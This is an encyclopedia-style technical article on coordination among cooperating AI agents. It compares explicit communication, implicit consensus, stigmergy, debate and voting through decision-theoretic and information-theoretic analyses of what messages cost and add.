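# Explicit communication and implicit consensus among cooperating AI agents: information, token cost and accuracy

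## What explicit communication and implicit consensus mean

AI agents working on the same task need a way to coordinate their choices. In explicit communication, one agent sends another a message meant to inform it. In implicit coordination, agents do not address messages to each other, and each infers what the others know or intend from their outputs, their actions, shared files or what it has learned to expect of them. Implicit consensus is agreement that arises without a binding joint decision, although researchers use the phrase in at least three senses. The choice between explicit and implicit coordination matters because messages between language models cost money and take time, and an agent that reads another agent's mistake may adopt it.

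Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, illustrate their method with a school math problem. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the task is to find the total number of gems. Two copies of a ChatGPT-type model work on it separately. One tries out values for the number of rubies, settles on 40 and answers 225. The other subtracts to get 140 rubies, doubles that to get 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595.

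Suppose the system must return a single number. It can show each agent the other's full working, as Du and colleagues do. The mistaken agent then corrects the rubies to 140 but still miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another round, it reaches 595. A design that uses fewer tokens would share only the answers, so the agent that answered 225 would learn that the other got 595 but not why. Or the agents could exchange nothing while a simple program counts their answers. With two agents the count is tied, and a third agent would break the tie, though possibly in favor of the wrong answer.

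### Agents, tokens and the context window

An agent is a language model, or another decision-making program, that receives inputs and chooses outputs or actions. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes language-model agents as repeating a loop in which they observe, reason, act through external tools, and update a memory with the results. Several agents may run on one model with identical instructions, as the two gem-counters did. They can still disagree, because a language model usually draws each next piece of text at random from the likely candidates, so two runs on the same question can diverge early.

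A token is a piece of text, roughly a short word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and providers charge by the token. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. The instructions, the question, the agent's earlier work and whatever the other agents have sent must all fit within that limit.

An agent generates a message token by token, and every recipient must process it before replying, so both writing and reading take computation. Commercial providers charge for input as well as output, usually at a lower rate for input. If three agents each write a 200-token explanation and read the other two, they write 600 tokens and read 1,200 in total. With five agents, the same exchange takes 1,000 tokens written and 4,000 read. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing groups of agents with single models at matched cost, therefore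 adds up input and output tokens over all calls and rounds. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also point out in *From Debate to Equilibrium* that several rounds of exchanged text can exceed the context window.

### Voting and debate

In a majority vote, agents answer independently and a program takes the most frequent answer. Self-consistency is a majority vote over several independent answers from one model, so the two are the same when every agent runs on the same model with the same prompt. Both require answers that can match, such as numbers or the letters of multiple-choice options, and a rule for split votes. For example, *CortexDebate* (2025) scores a question as wrong if all the agents give different final answers.

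Debate adds reading. Each agent answers alone, then receives the others' responses and revises its own, over one or more rounds. The name suggests a contest, but in the cooperative version nobody defends an assigned side and no judge picks a winner. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a notation that makes the options easy to compare. Let $x$ be the question, let $z_i^{(t)}$ be everything agent $i$ writes in round $t$, explanation included, and let $a_i^{(t)}$ be the answer alone, which a program extracts from that text. Leaving aside the role instructions that the paper studies, an agent in any round after the first produces

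$$z_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{LLM}_i\left(x,\; H_i^{(t-1)},\; Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}\right),$$

where $H_i^{(t-1)}$ is the agent's own dialogue history and $Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}$ contains the full responses of all the other agents in the previous round. Put the others' bare answers in place of $Z_{-i}^{(t-1)}$ and the agents exchange answers only. Delete the term and each agent simply goes on thinking by itself.

Many debates end with a vote, so debate and voting are not really opposing methods. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the majority response after the last round becomes the group's answer. The dispute is about whether agents should read each other's responses between the first answers and the final count.

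Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classifies systems as communicating or non-communicating by what each call to a model reads. A "thread" is a sequence of calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. A system is non-communicating if no call reads another thread's output and a fixed rule, such as a count, produces the final answer. A single call that reads across threads makes the system communicating, even if the model ignores what it reads. If five agents exchange no messages but a sixth model reads their answers and writes the best one, the system is therefore communicating, because a model rather than a count produces the final answer.

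### Messages, commitment and visibility

Communicating, reaching consensus and sharing everything can vary independently among agents, though people often speak of them as a package. If five models answer a question separately and a program counts their answers to choose one, the group commits to an answer without the models exchanging any messages. Five firefighting drones could discuss a fire at length and still each fly wherever it judged best, without making a joint commitment.

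Agents that send messages also differ in how much they see of each other's outputs. *CortexDebate* distinguishes full debate, in which every agent debates with all the others, from part debate, in which each agent hears from only some of them. Visibility is greatest in complete-information interaction, in which every agent sees the others' full outputs before it answers.

An agent that reads everything the others write may still not know everything they know. If one agent has read a document that the rest lack and leaves it out of its response, the others won't learn about the document from reading that response. It therefore matters whether a group works with shared information, where every agent receives the same question and evidence, or with divided information, where each agent holds evidence that the others lack.

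### Three senses of "implicit consensus"

In one use of the idea, agents coordinate through learned beliefs. Each answering agent in ECON, the system of Xie and colleagues, keeps a learned numerical summary of the situation and of how the other agents are likely to behave. It adjusts its way of answering to fit that summary, without reading the other agents' answers. The consensus is implicit because the agents come to coordinate without debating. ECON removes direct messages between the answering agents, but a coordinator model still sends them a short strategy at the start, then reads and merges their answers. Xie and colleagues write that ECON "does not eliminate inter-agent communication entirely", and it counts as a communicating system by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test.

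Wu and Ito (2025), in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, mean something quite different. Their agents talk. In each round of their simulations, every agent reads the earlier transcript and writes a message with suggestions, arguments or evidence. Under explicit consensus the group then unifies on one action, for example by a vote, so that every agent $i$ carries out

$$a_i(t) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[v_j(t) = a\right],$$

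where $v_j(t)$ is the vote of agent $j$ and the sum counts the votes for action $a$. A prompt that orders the agents to converge on one plan counts as explicit consensus as well. Under implicit consensus each agent takes the same discussion $D(t)$ and picks its own action from it. The actions may line up only partly, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "consensus", and Wu and Ito want it that way: they measure how far each agent strays from the group's average action and treat some straying as useful.

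In this sense, "implicit" describes the agents' commitment, not their messages. Agents write and read a discussion in both conditions, so the definition by itself saves hardly any tokens, and a result in favour of implicit consensus here would not show that agents can stop communicating. The terminology can also mislead because Wu and Ito treat a majority vote as the mark of *explicit* consensus, while debate researchers use it as the standard example of agents that do not communicate.

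The remaining sense comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. *Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts explicit communication with agents that form a consensus from their own local observations, without communicating. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier system of this kind in *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In the battle game StarCraft II, each unit sees only its own surroundings, but all the units' views at one moment show the same battlefield. During training, a network learns to assign these views to the same one of $K$ classes. During play, each agent gives the network only its own view and takes the most probable class as its picture of the overall situation. If training has worked,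 the agents hold the same picture without having sent anything, which Xu and colleagues liken to the "tacit agreement" of human groups.

The agreement here is about the state of the world. Each agent combines this shared picture with what it sees locally, so two agents with the same picture may be right to act differently. The agreement depends on a training phase in which the agents' views are available together.

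Li and colleagues formalize the goal as shrinking the distance $\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert$ towards zero for every pair of agents, where $c_i$ is the consensus value that agent $i$ infers. They note that agents could agree perfectly by all outputting the same constant whatever they observe, but that constant would carry no information about the battlefield. To prevent this, they build a global consensus during training, require a second network to reconstruct the overall state and the agents' actions from it, and train each agent's local version to match it. Their system, COCOM, also uses explicit messages because local views can be too narrow to support a consensus. A learned gate controls when an agent broadcasts information beyond the consensus.

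### Traces in a shared workspace

Agents can also inform one another through what they do. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of communication among language-model agents, counts both observable behaviour and changes in the environment as implicit communication. Researchers in reinforcement learning deliberately use this kind of communication. *Learning to Construct Implicit Communication Channel* (2024) includes tests on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and a well-chosen move can give a partner information.

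When the information is stored in a lasting trace, researchers use the term stigmergy, which biologists first applied to termites building a nest. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) follows the theorist Francis Heylighen in listing four components: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace itself, and a rule that links traces to later actions. For language-model agents, the medium may be a shared document, a code repository, a layer of annotations or a task queue, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

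Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, trace one case from an October 2026 run with the model GPT-6 Astra. Four agents received short arithmetic tasks and shared a small storage area, which the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace without mentioning other agents. One agent had to find $C_B$, the digit sum of 861298, and another had to find $C_A$, the digit sum of 659838. Both had to report $C_A$ times $C_B$, and neither had the other's number. Each listed the storage, found it empty and saved its own result, 34 or 39, under the symbol in its task. When each listed the storage again, it saw the missing symbol, read the value and submitted 1326, without any agent having addressed a message to another.

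In the same run, the other two agents happened to save unrelated results under the same name. The later entry overwrote the earlier one, so an agent that had written 52 read back 77. It judged 77 incorrect and submitted 52. Information passed between agents here too, but it didn't help them coordinate. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore distinguish the fact that one agent read another's entry from any claim that the agents meant to communicate, or that the entry changed what the agent that read it did.

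*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes stigmergy as coordination "without explicit communication overhead". Agents that coordinate this way send no messages, but they still use tokens, since each look at the storage is another call to the model and the agent must read whatever text it finds there. The line between stigmergy and explicit communication is also blurry. Yan and colleagues describe "blackboard" systems, in which agents post updates to a central store for others to read, and these posts are effectively messages without a named recipient.

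### A scale of exchange

The arrangements can be roughly ordered by how much information an agent receives from the others before it settles on its answer or action.

| Level of exchange | What reaches the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; a program counts the answers | Majority vote, self-consistency |
| Common training | Nothing during the task; earlier training has aligned the agents' views | Xu and colleagues |
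| Beliefs and a coordinator | A strategy and a merged answer from the coordinator | Xie and colleagues |
| Traces | Whatever others have left in the workspace, if the agent looks | Abrahamsson and colleagues |
| Answers only | The others' bare answers | Debate without explanations |
| Partial messages | Full responses from some agents | Part debate in *CortexDebate* |
| Complete-information interaction | Full responses from all agents | Debate in Du and colleagues, after the first round |

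The order is loose in the middle because a trace may be a single number or an entire code repository. Some systems also occupy more than one position on the scale. COCOM sits at common training while its gates are closed and moves towards messages as they open, and Xie and colleagues also built a variant of ECON with complete interaction among the agents. Wu and Ito's two conditions can share a row because the scale measures what agents receive, not whether they must then act as one. When every agent sees the whole discussion, that row is the last one.

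## When a message is worth its cost in decision theory

Long before agents were language models, researchers studied how a team should act when its members share a goal but see different parts of the world, and how much reward it should give up to let one member tell the others what it has seen. The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

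### The Dec-POMDP

In an ordinary Markov decision process, one agent sees the state of the world, chooses an action and collects a reward. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. If the agent gets only a clue about the state, the process is partially observable. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) extends this to several agents who earn a common reward while each sees only its own clues. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) builds the two-agent model from the components in the table below.

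For example, suppose one of two sites, North or South, is correct, with equal probability, and only agent A learns which. Agents A and B earn 10 between them if both reach the correct site, and nothing otherwise.

| Component | Meaning | In the two-site example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | The possible states of the world, including a starting state | Which site is correct, and where A and B are |
| $A_1, A_2$ | Each agent's possible actions | Go north, go south or wait |
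| $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ | The probability that the two actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$ | Chance picks the site in the first step; after that, every move succeeds |
| $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ | The reward to the team as a whole | 10 when both arrive at the correct site |
| $\Omega_1, \Omega_2$ | What each agent may observe | A observes "north" or "south"; B observes nothing useful |
| $O(o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2, s')$ | The probability of each pair of observations | A's observation is always accurate |
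| $T$ | The number of steps | Two: one to learn the site, one to move |

A local policy specifies what an agent does after every possible sequence of its own observations. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent, and the optimal joint policy has the highest expected total reward. The agents can plan together beforehand, with full knowledge of the model, but each must then act only on its own observations.

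Goldman and Zilberstein's version with messages, the Dec-POMDP-Com, adds an alphabet of messages, $\Sigma$, and a cost function, $C_\Sigma$, which assigns a cost to each message. The alphabet includes a null message, which stands for saying nothing and has zero cost. In each step the agents act, observe and then send a message, which arrives at once. Each local policy therefore includes a policy for choosing actions and another for choosing messages. The cost can represent bandwidth, the work of composing the message, or the risk that a competitor learns something from it.

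### The value of a message

The value of a message $\sigma$ is the rise in expected joint reward that it brings, minus its cost:

$$\text{value}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{with } \sigma] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{without } \sigma] - C_\Sigma(\sigma).$$

Both expectations assume that the team chooses the best plan available to it, so the comparison is between the best plan with the message and the best plan without it.

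Suppose B cannot see A. B must guess the site and will be right half the time, so the best silent plan is a fixed default, such as both going north, which earns 5 on average. If A tells B the site at a cost of $c$, they earn $10 - c$. This is $5 - c$ more than they earn in silence, so the message is worth sending when $c$ is below 5.

Suppose B can instead watch A set off and then follow, with a delay that reduces the payoff by 1. Watching earns 9, so sending the same message is better only when $c$ is below 1. A knows the same things as before, but the message has lost most of its value because B can now learn most of them by watching.

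A convention can reduce how often agents need to send messages. If the agents agree beforehand that silence means North, A needs to send a message only when the correct site is South. They then incur $c$ half the time, so their average payoff is $10 - c/2$, which beats the fixed default when $c$ is below 10 and beats watching when $c$ is below 2. Similarly, when a colleague has promised to report any problems, silence indicates that they have found none.

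### Why the best policy is hard to find

With two sites the best policy is easy to see, but in general it is extremely hard to compute. Bernstein and colleagues asked whether, given a Dec-POMDP, a number of steps $T$ and a target $K$, some joint policy earns at least $K$ on average. They proved that this question is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents of two or more. Roughly, NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest among them. No algorithm can solve every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a single agent, the same question is solvable in polynomial time if the agent sees the state, and in exponential time if it sees only clues about the state.

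The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a huge grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break the rules about which tiles may sit side by side. Since neither agent knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole grid. If they could compare squares for free, they would only need two tiles that fit together.

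The number of policies illustrates the difficulty. Goldman and Zilberstein count about $|A_i|^{|\Omega_i|^T}$ local policies for each agent. An agent with two actions and two observations has 256 policies for three steps and more than four billion for five.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that there are fewer steps than states and that each entry in the tables of probabilities and rewards has a fixed size. Their result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so particular problems may be much easier. The Dec-MDP is the special case in which the agents' observations together determine the state. The conference paper proves the same hardness for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents, and the later journal version of *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* extends the result to two agents.

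When messages are free, they can make planning easier, since agents who tell each other everything are in effect a single agent. If a free exchange reveals the whole state, the agents should talk constantly, and Goldman and Zilberstein note that the problem then becomes solvable in polynomial time. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) includes a similar result for a closely related model, in which agents with free messages should always share their true observations.

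When messages have a cost, the advantage disappears in the worst case, because the cost may be so high that the best policy never sends any and the planner faces the original problem. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that costed communication leaves the general problem as hard as before. They also identify an easier class of Dec-MDPs, in which neither agent's movements or observations depend on the other's. Planning there is NP-complete, with or without costed messages. In all these cases, messages with a low enough cost still raise the team's reward, but they don't make the best policy easier to find.

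A practical planner can settle for a good policy rather than an optimal one. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) lets each agent follow its own plan between messages and assumes that all agents learn the full state at every exchange. If a designer supplies the separate plans, a polynomial-time algorithm can determine when the agents should communicate. The resulting policy may be suboptimal because the method computes each agent's behaviour between messages separately.

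### Direct and indirect communication

When B follows A to the site, A's movement serves as a message. Goldman and Zilberstein call this indirect communication, meaning that one agent's action affects what another observes. They prove that any Dec-MDP with direct messages can be turned into one with only indirect communication, with a modest (polynomial) increase in size.

The construction adds one bit to the state. When the bit is 0, the agents act as usual. When it is 1, each agent's action is to display its latest observation, which the other agent sees perfectly. The bit then returns to 0, and the rest of the state stays the same. The proof requires that all messages cost the same and that agents send only observations.

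In this framework, a message is an action whose only effect is that another agent sees it. The result doesn't mean that watching is as good as being told in a given environment, because the construction supplies a perfect channel that B lacks when it follows A and loses a point to the delay.

Goldman and Zilberstein also show that if every message costs the same, there is an optimal policy in which each agent sends either nothing or its last observation. They assume a Dec-MDP in which messages arrive instantly and without errors, and an agent that sends its observation also receives the other's. The two current observations together then reveal the whole state, so older observations, instructions and promises add no information about it.

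This result depends on both equal message costs and the Dec-MDP setting. If longer messages cost more, as they do when agents pay by the token, a shorter summary may be better. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of a robot that sends only one of its two coordinates because that costs less and is just as useful. If the agents' observations are noisy, sending only the latest one is not enough. For example, an agent that has listened at a door five times and heard a tiger four times should report more than the fifth sound.

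### When agents can talk only some of the time

In a Dec-POMDP-Com, an agent can always send a message if the team accepts the communication cost. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, drop that assumption. In their model, agents can share information with a probability that may depend on the state and on their actions. An agent may therefore have a reason to go somewhere just because it will be able to communicate there. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP and the Dec-POMDP-Com, and that planning remains NEXP-complete.

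They also computed the best achievable reward on several small benchmark problems with no sharing, with sharing in some situations, and with full sharing. The difference in reward between full sharing and no sharing is the most that all of a team's messages could be worth.

| Problem and number of steps | No sharing | Some sharing | Full sharing | Full minus none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 45.33 |
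| Firefighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0.09 |
| Box pushing, 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 0.96 |
| Medical evacuation, 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0.02 |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 3.35 |

Even in toy problems, there is no general cost below which a team should communicate. In the tiger problem, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. Each sound is accurate 75% of the time, and the team loses 100 if the agents open different doors. Sharing what they have heard quadruples the reward. In the firefighting problem, two agents choose which of three houses to protect, and sharing barely changes the reward. In the evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship must collect a patient together, and a single extra step changes how much sharing helps.

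Planning is harder without communication, and the running times reflect this. On the tiger problem, the solver took 1 second for eight steps, 6 seconds for nine and 271 seconds for ten without sharing. With full sharing, it took less than a second for each.

### Longer messages or more agents

When a team's budget is fixed, spending more on messages also leaves less for agents. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) analyse this trade-off for agents arranged in a tree. The agents at the bottom (the leaves) each answer a yes-or-no question. Each node above them takes the majority answer of the $b$ agents directly below it, where $b$ is odd, and passes it up until a single answer reaches the top.

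The tree reduces how much text any one reader must fit in its context window. A central reader of $N$ messages, each $m$ tokens long, needs room for $Nm$ tokens, while a node in the tree needs room for only $bm$. Liu and colleagues show that an ideal central reader with an unlimited window would never do worse than the tree, because summaries can lose information but cannot add it.

Let each leaf spend $x$ tokens on its own reasoning. A message costs about $2m$ tokens, since one agent writes it and another reads it, and a large tree has about $b/(b-1)$ messages per leaf. The total budget is therefore

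$$B \approx N(x + c_0), \qquad c_0 = \frac{2mb}{b-1}.$$

With groups of three, $c_0$ is $3m$. If each leaf takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a budget of 100,000 tokens is enough for about 77 leaves when messages are 100 tokens long, but only 40 when they are 500 tokens long.

In return, longer messages are more faithful. Liu and colleagues measure the quality of an answer by its bias $\mu$, the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. Guessing has a bias of 0, and an agent that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2. A message of length $m$ preserves a fraction $\gamma(m)$ of the sender's bias, and that fraction rises towards 1 as $m$ increases.

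A majority vote among three independent agents turns a bias of $u$ into $(3u - u^3)/2$, which is about $1.5u$ when $u$ is small. Three agents that are each right 60% of the time are therefore right 64.8% of the time together. But if their messages preserve only 0.6 of the bias, the node above them is right about 59% of the time, so the team would do better to use a single agent's answer directly.

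Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues represent this with a correlation $\rho$: with probability $\rho$ the whole group votes as one, and the majority adds nothing. Each layer of the tree then multiplies a small bias by about

$$\alpha = \gamma(m)\left[\rho + (1-\rho)\,g_b\right],$$

where $g_b$ is the gain from an independent vote, 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. The true gain is never above $\alpha$, because voting helps less as the bias grows. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the bias therefore dwindles from layer to layer and a deep tree ends up guessing. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the bias grows until it reaches a ceiling. For groups of three, the threshold is a fidelity of about 0.67 when the agents err independently and 0.8 when $\rho$ is 0.5. Just above the threshold the ceiling is low: independent agents with a fidelity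 of 0.7 never get past about 77% accuracy, however many the team adds.

A tree that improves on its leaves may still be worse than one agent with the whole budget. Suppose that a single agent's bias grows with the tokens it spends as $kx^\beta$. A tree of $L$ layers has $N = b^L$ leaves and multiplies their bias by about $\alpha^L$, which equals $N^s$ with $s = \log\alpha / \log b$. At the same total cost, the comparison is

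$$\underbrace{k x^{\beta} \left(\frac{B}{x + c_0}\right)^{s}}_{\text{tree}} \quad \text{against} \quad \underbrace{k B^{\beta}}_{\text{one agent}}.$$

As the budget grows, the tree can outperform the single agent only if $s$ exceeds $\beta$. With groups of three, a fidelity of 0.9 and a $\beta$ of 0.2, $s$ is about 0.27 if the agents err independently, so the tree can do better. If $\rho$ is 0.3, $\alpha$ is still above 1, but $s$ falls to about 0.18 and the single agent does better. Liu and colleagues also prove that $s$ can never exceed 1/2, so this kind of tree has no such advantage if a single agent's bias grows at least as fast as the square root of its budget.

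When $s$ exceeds $\beta$, the best amount of reasoning per leaf is $x^* = \beta c_0/(s - \beta)$, and the tree overtakes the single agent above a certain budget. This threshold is higher when messages use more tokens or when $s$ only just exceeds $\beta$. For a fixed group size, the best message length never falls as the budget grows, so a team with a larger budget should compress its messages less. These formulas hold only while the bias is small. Near the ceiling, extra leaves add almost nothing, and the team needs more faithful messages or more varied agents.

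Liu and colleagues checked the threshold on simulated votes, which followed the predictions closely. They ran no experiments of their own with language models.

### What the models omit

A Dec-POMDP requires a complete list of states, along with every probability and reward. Nobody can specify all of these for a team that is debugging software or drafting a report, so the value of a message between language models has to be measured in experiments. The fixed-budget model requires less information, but someone must still measure $\beta$, $\gamma(m)$ and $\rho$ for each model and type of task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these quantities may change with the prompt, the tools and the depth of the tree, and that real messages carry far more than one vote. They also count each message as read only once, although an agent in a conversation may reread the earlier messages at every turn.

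The theory also assumes that readers use messages optimally. An optimal team can ignore an unhelpful message, so it loses at most the cost of sending it. A language model may adopt a mistake from a message, as the agent with the correct gem count could have done. In that case, even a free message has negative value. In the tree, the only effect of longer messages is to improve fidelity. If agents also read one another's arguments before voting, longer messages could make their errors more alike and raise $\rho$.

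The theory also leaves out a benefit of messages. If all the agents in a Dec-POMDP see the same things, messages between them have no value, because each agent could work out the best joint plan for itself. But two language models with the same question and the same evidence often reach different answers, and one may have found a step that the other missed.

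## What messages can add to a joint answer in theory

A message can help an agent by supplying evidence it lacked, or reasoning it could have done itself but did not. Information theory sets exact limits on how much evidence messages can add. Researchers study the reasoning by modeling how agents change their answers after reading one another's.

### Mutual information and the data processing inequality

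Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a question has four equally likely answers, the entropy $H(Y)$ of the correct answer $Y$ is 2 bits. A clue $X$ that always rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, written $H(Y \mid X)$. The mutual information between the clue and the answer is the difference,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

which is 1 bit here. A clue that never changes the odds has a mutual information of zero.

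Now suppose that someone writes a message $M$ using only a body of evidence $C$ and perhaps some random choices unrelated to the answer. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

$$I(Y;M) \le I(Y;C).$$

This is the general rule behind Liu and colleagues' point that summaries can lose information but cannot add it.

Tran and Kiela (2026) apply this inequality to teams of language models in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They let $C$ be the full context available to a single agent and treat a team's messages as a function of it, $M = g(C)$. The messages then carry no more information about the answer than the context does.

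They also show that the best possible reader of the full context $C$ makes no more errors than the best possible reader of the messages $M$. A reader of $C$ can generate the same messages and apply any rule the team could use to answer from them, so it can always match the team. It may also do better by using details the messages left out.

The argument assumes that one agent holds all of $C$. If each agent has a different document, no agent has the full context until the others send it their documents, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a single agent.

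It also assumes that the agent uses everything in its context, which language models often fail to do when the context is long or noisy. Tran and Kiela represent this with a degraded context $\tilde{C}_\alpha$, where a larger $\alpha$ means the agent has more trouble recovering the relevant information. The inequality still guarantees that neither $\tilde{C}_\alpha$ nor $M$ carries more information than $C$, but it no longer determines which of the two carries more. Three agents that each read a third of a long file might pass on a decisive line that a single agent reading the whole file overlooks. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that a single agent's advantage shrinks as its use of context gets worse.

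They present the argument as a case for single agents under a fixed token budget, but the inequality doesn't include a budget. It compares what ideal readers could conclude, however much computation they would need.

### When the agents share all their evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's PACE paper, from November 2026, contains a companion result for groups. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be the evidence that every agent receives, $X_1, \ldots, X_K$ the agents' private evidence, and $\mathcal{H}^{(T)}$ the transcript of all their messages over $T$ rounds. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that

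$$I(Y; X_1, \ldots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad I(Y; \mathcal{H}^{(T)} \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

If the private evidence adds no information about the answer beyond the shared evidence, the messages add none either. Agents write their first messages from their evidence and some random choices, and later messages depend on these and the earlier messages. The whole transcript is therefore a function of the evidence and of randomness unrelated to the answer, so by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the answer than the evidence does. The result holds for every protocol, with any number of agents and rounds, as long as the agents have no tools that bring in outside information.

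Both this result and Tran and Kiela's concern an ideal reader that draws every conclusion its evidence supports. Real agents can fall short of that, as the one that miscounted the gems did, so neither result implies that debate must be less accurate than other methods using the same number of tokens.

Five independent answers to one question contain no more information than the question does, yet a majority vote among them is often more accurate than a single answer. A lack of added information therefore doesn't make debate useless either. As Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes, a model with limited computation can improve by computing more on the same prompt, and exchanging messages is one way to do that extra computation. Experiments are needed to show whether it works better than drawing more independent answers.

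### Three bits and their exclusive-or

When evidence is divided among agents, messages can let them determine an answer they could otherwise only guess. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and must say whether the number of ones is odd. The answer is the exclusive-or of the bits, $Y = X_1 \oplus X_2 \oplus X_3$, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even.

An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of being right. Learning a second bit doesn't help, because the answer still depends on the third. In symbols, $I(Y;X_i) = 0$ and $I(Y;X_j \mid X_i) = 0$, but $I(Y;X_1,X_2,X_3) = 1$ bit. If each agent announces its bit, these three one-bit messages give every agent enough information to work out the answer.

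A team that valued each message separately would send none of them, because no single bit improves anyone's guess. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses the example to show that a test for useful private evidence must consider all the evidence together.

A vote without messages can't match this. If the agents guess at random, their majority is right half the time. They can do better by agreeing in advance that each will vote for the opposite of its own bit. Each agent is still right only half the time, but the majority is right in six of the eight possible cases and wrong only when all three bits are the same.

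Useful private evidence makes a gain possible but doesn't guarantee one, because agents may fail to mention what they know or misread what others tell them. If each of three agents independently mentions its bit with probability 0.9, the group hears all three bits with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. It must guess in the remaining cases, so it is right about 86% of the time. If the answer requires ten pieces of evidence instead of three, the agents mention all of them only about 35% of the time.

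### A model in which debate leaves beliefs unchanged on average

When agents share all their evidence, the outcome depends on how they respond to one another's answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent's belief as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights and then draws an answer from those probabilities.) After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents it read that gave that answer.

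Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 0.6. It reads the answers of three agents with the same belief and adds 1 to the weight of an answer each time an agent gives it. On average 1.8 of the three are correct and 1.2 are wrong, so the expected weights are 7.8 and 5.2. The expected belief is $7.8/13$, still 0.6.

| Correct answers among the three | Probability | New weights | New belief |
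|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 9 and 4 | 0.692 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 8 and 5 | 0.615 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 7 and 6 | 0.538 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 6 and 7 | 0.462 |

The belief always moves, but the upward and downward moves balance. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. For the general case, let $A$ be the agent's total weight, $p$ its belief in the correct answer and $n$ the number of answers it reads. If the agents that gave those answers have an average belief of $p$ as well, then

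$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}] = \frac{pA + np}{A + n} = p.$$

The total weight after the round is $A + n$ whatever the others answer, so it is enough to average the numerator.

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for nearly all of the benefit of a debate that ends with a vote. This fits their measurements, in which average accuracy stayed roughly level on most benchmarks. In the example, a vote among three such agents is right 64.8% of the time before the round and 64.6% of the time afterwards if each agent reads all three answers. Accuracy falls slightly because the agents all move in the same direction, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

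The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads. This holds when identical agents all read everyone's answers, including their own, because they then make the same update every time. It can fail when agents read only some of the others. Choi and colleagues describe three agents in a line, each with weights of 1 and 1, where only the agent at one end answers correctly. Their beliefs become 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4, so in the next round the belief of the agent that answered correctly is expected to fall, and the belief of the agent at the other end is expected to rise.

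The condition also fails for individual agents when their starting beliefs differ. If two agents have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3, each with a total weight of 10, and each reads both answers, their expected beliefs become 0.85 and 0.35. The weaker agent's gain equals the stronger one's loss, so the group's average remains 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that this average is a martingale whenever all agents read one another and have equal total weights.

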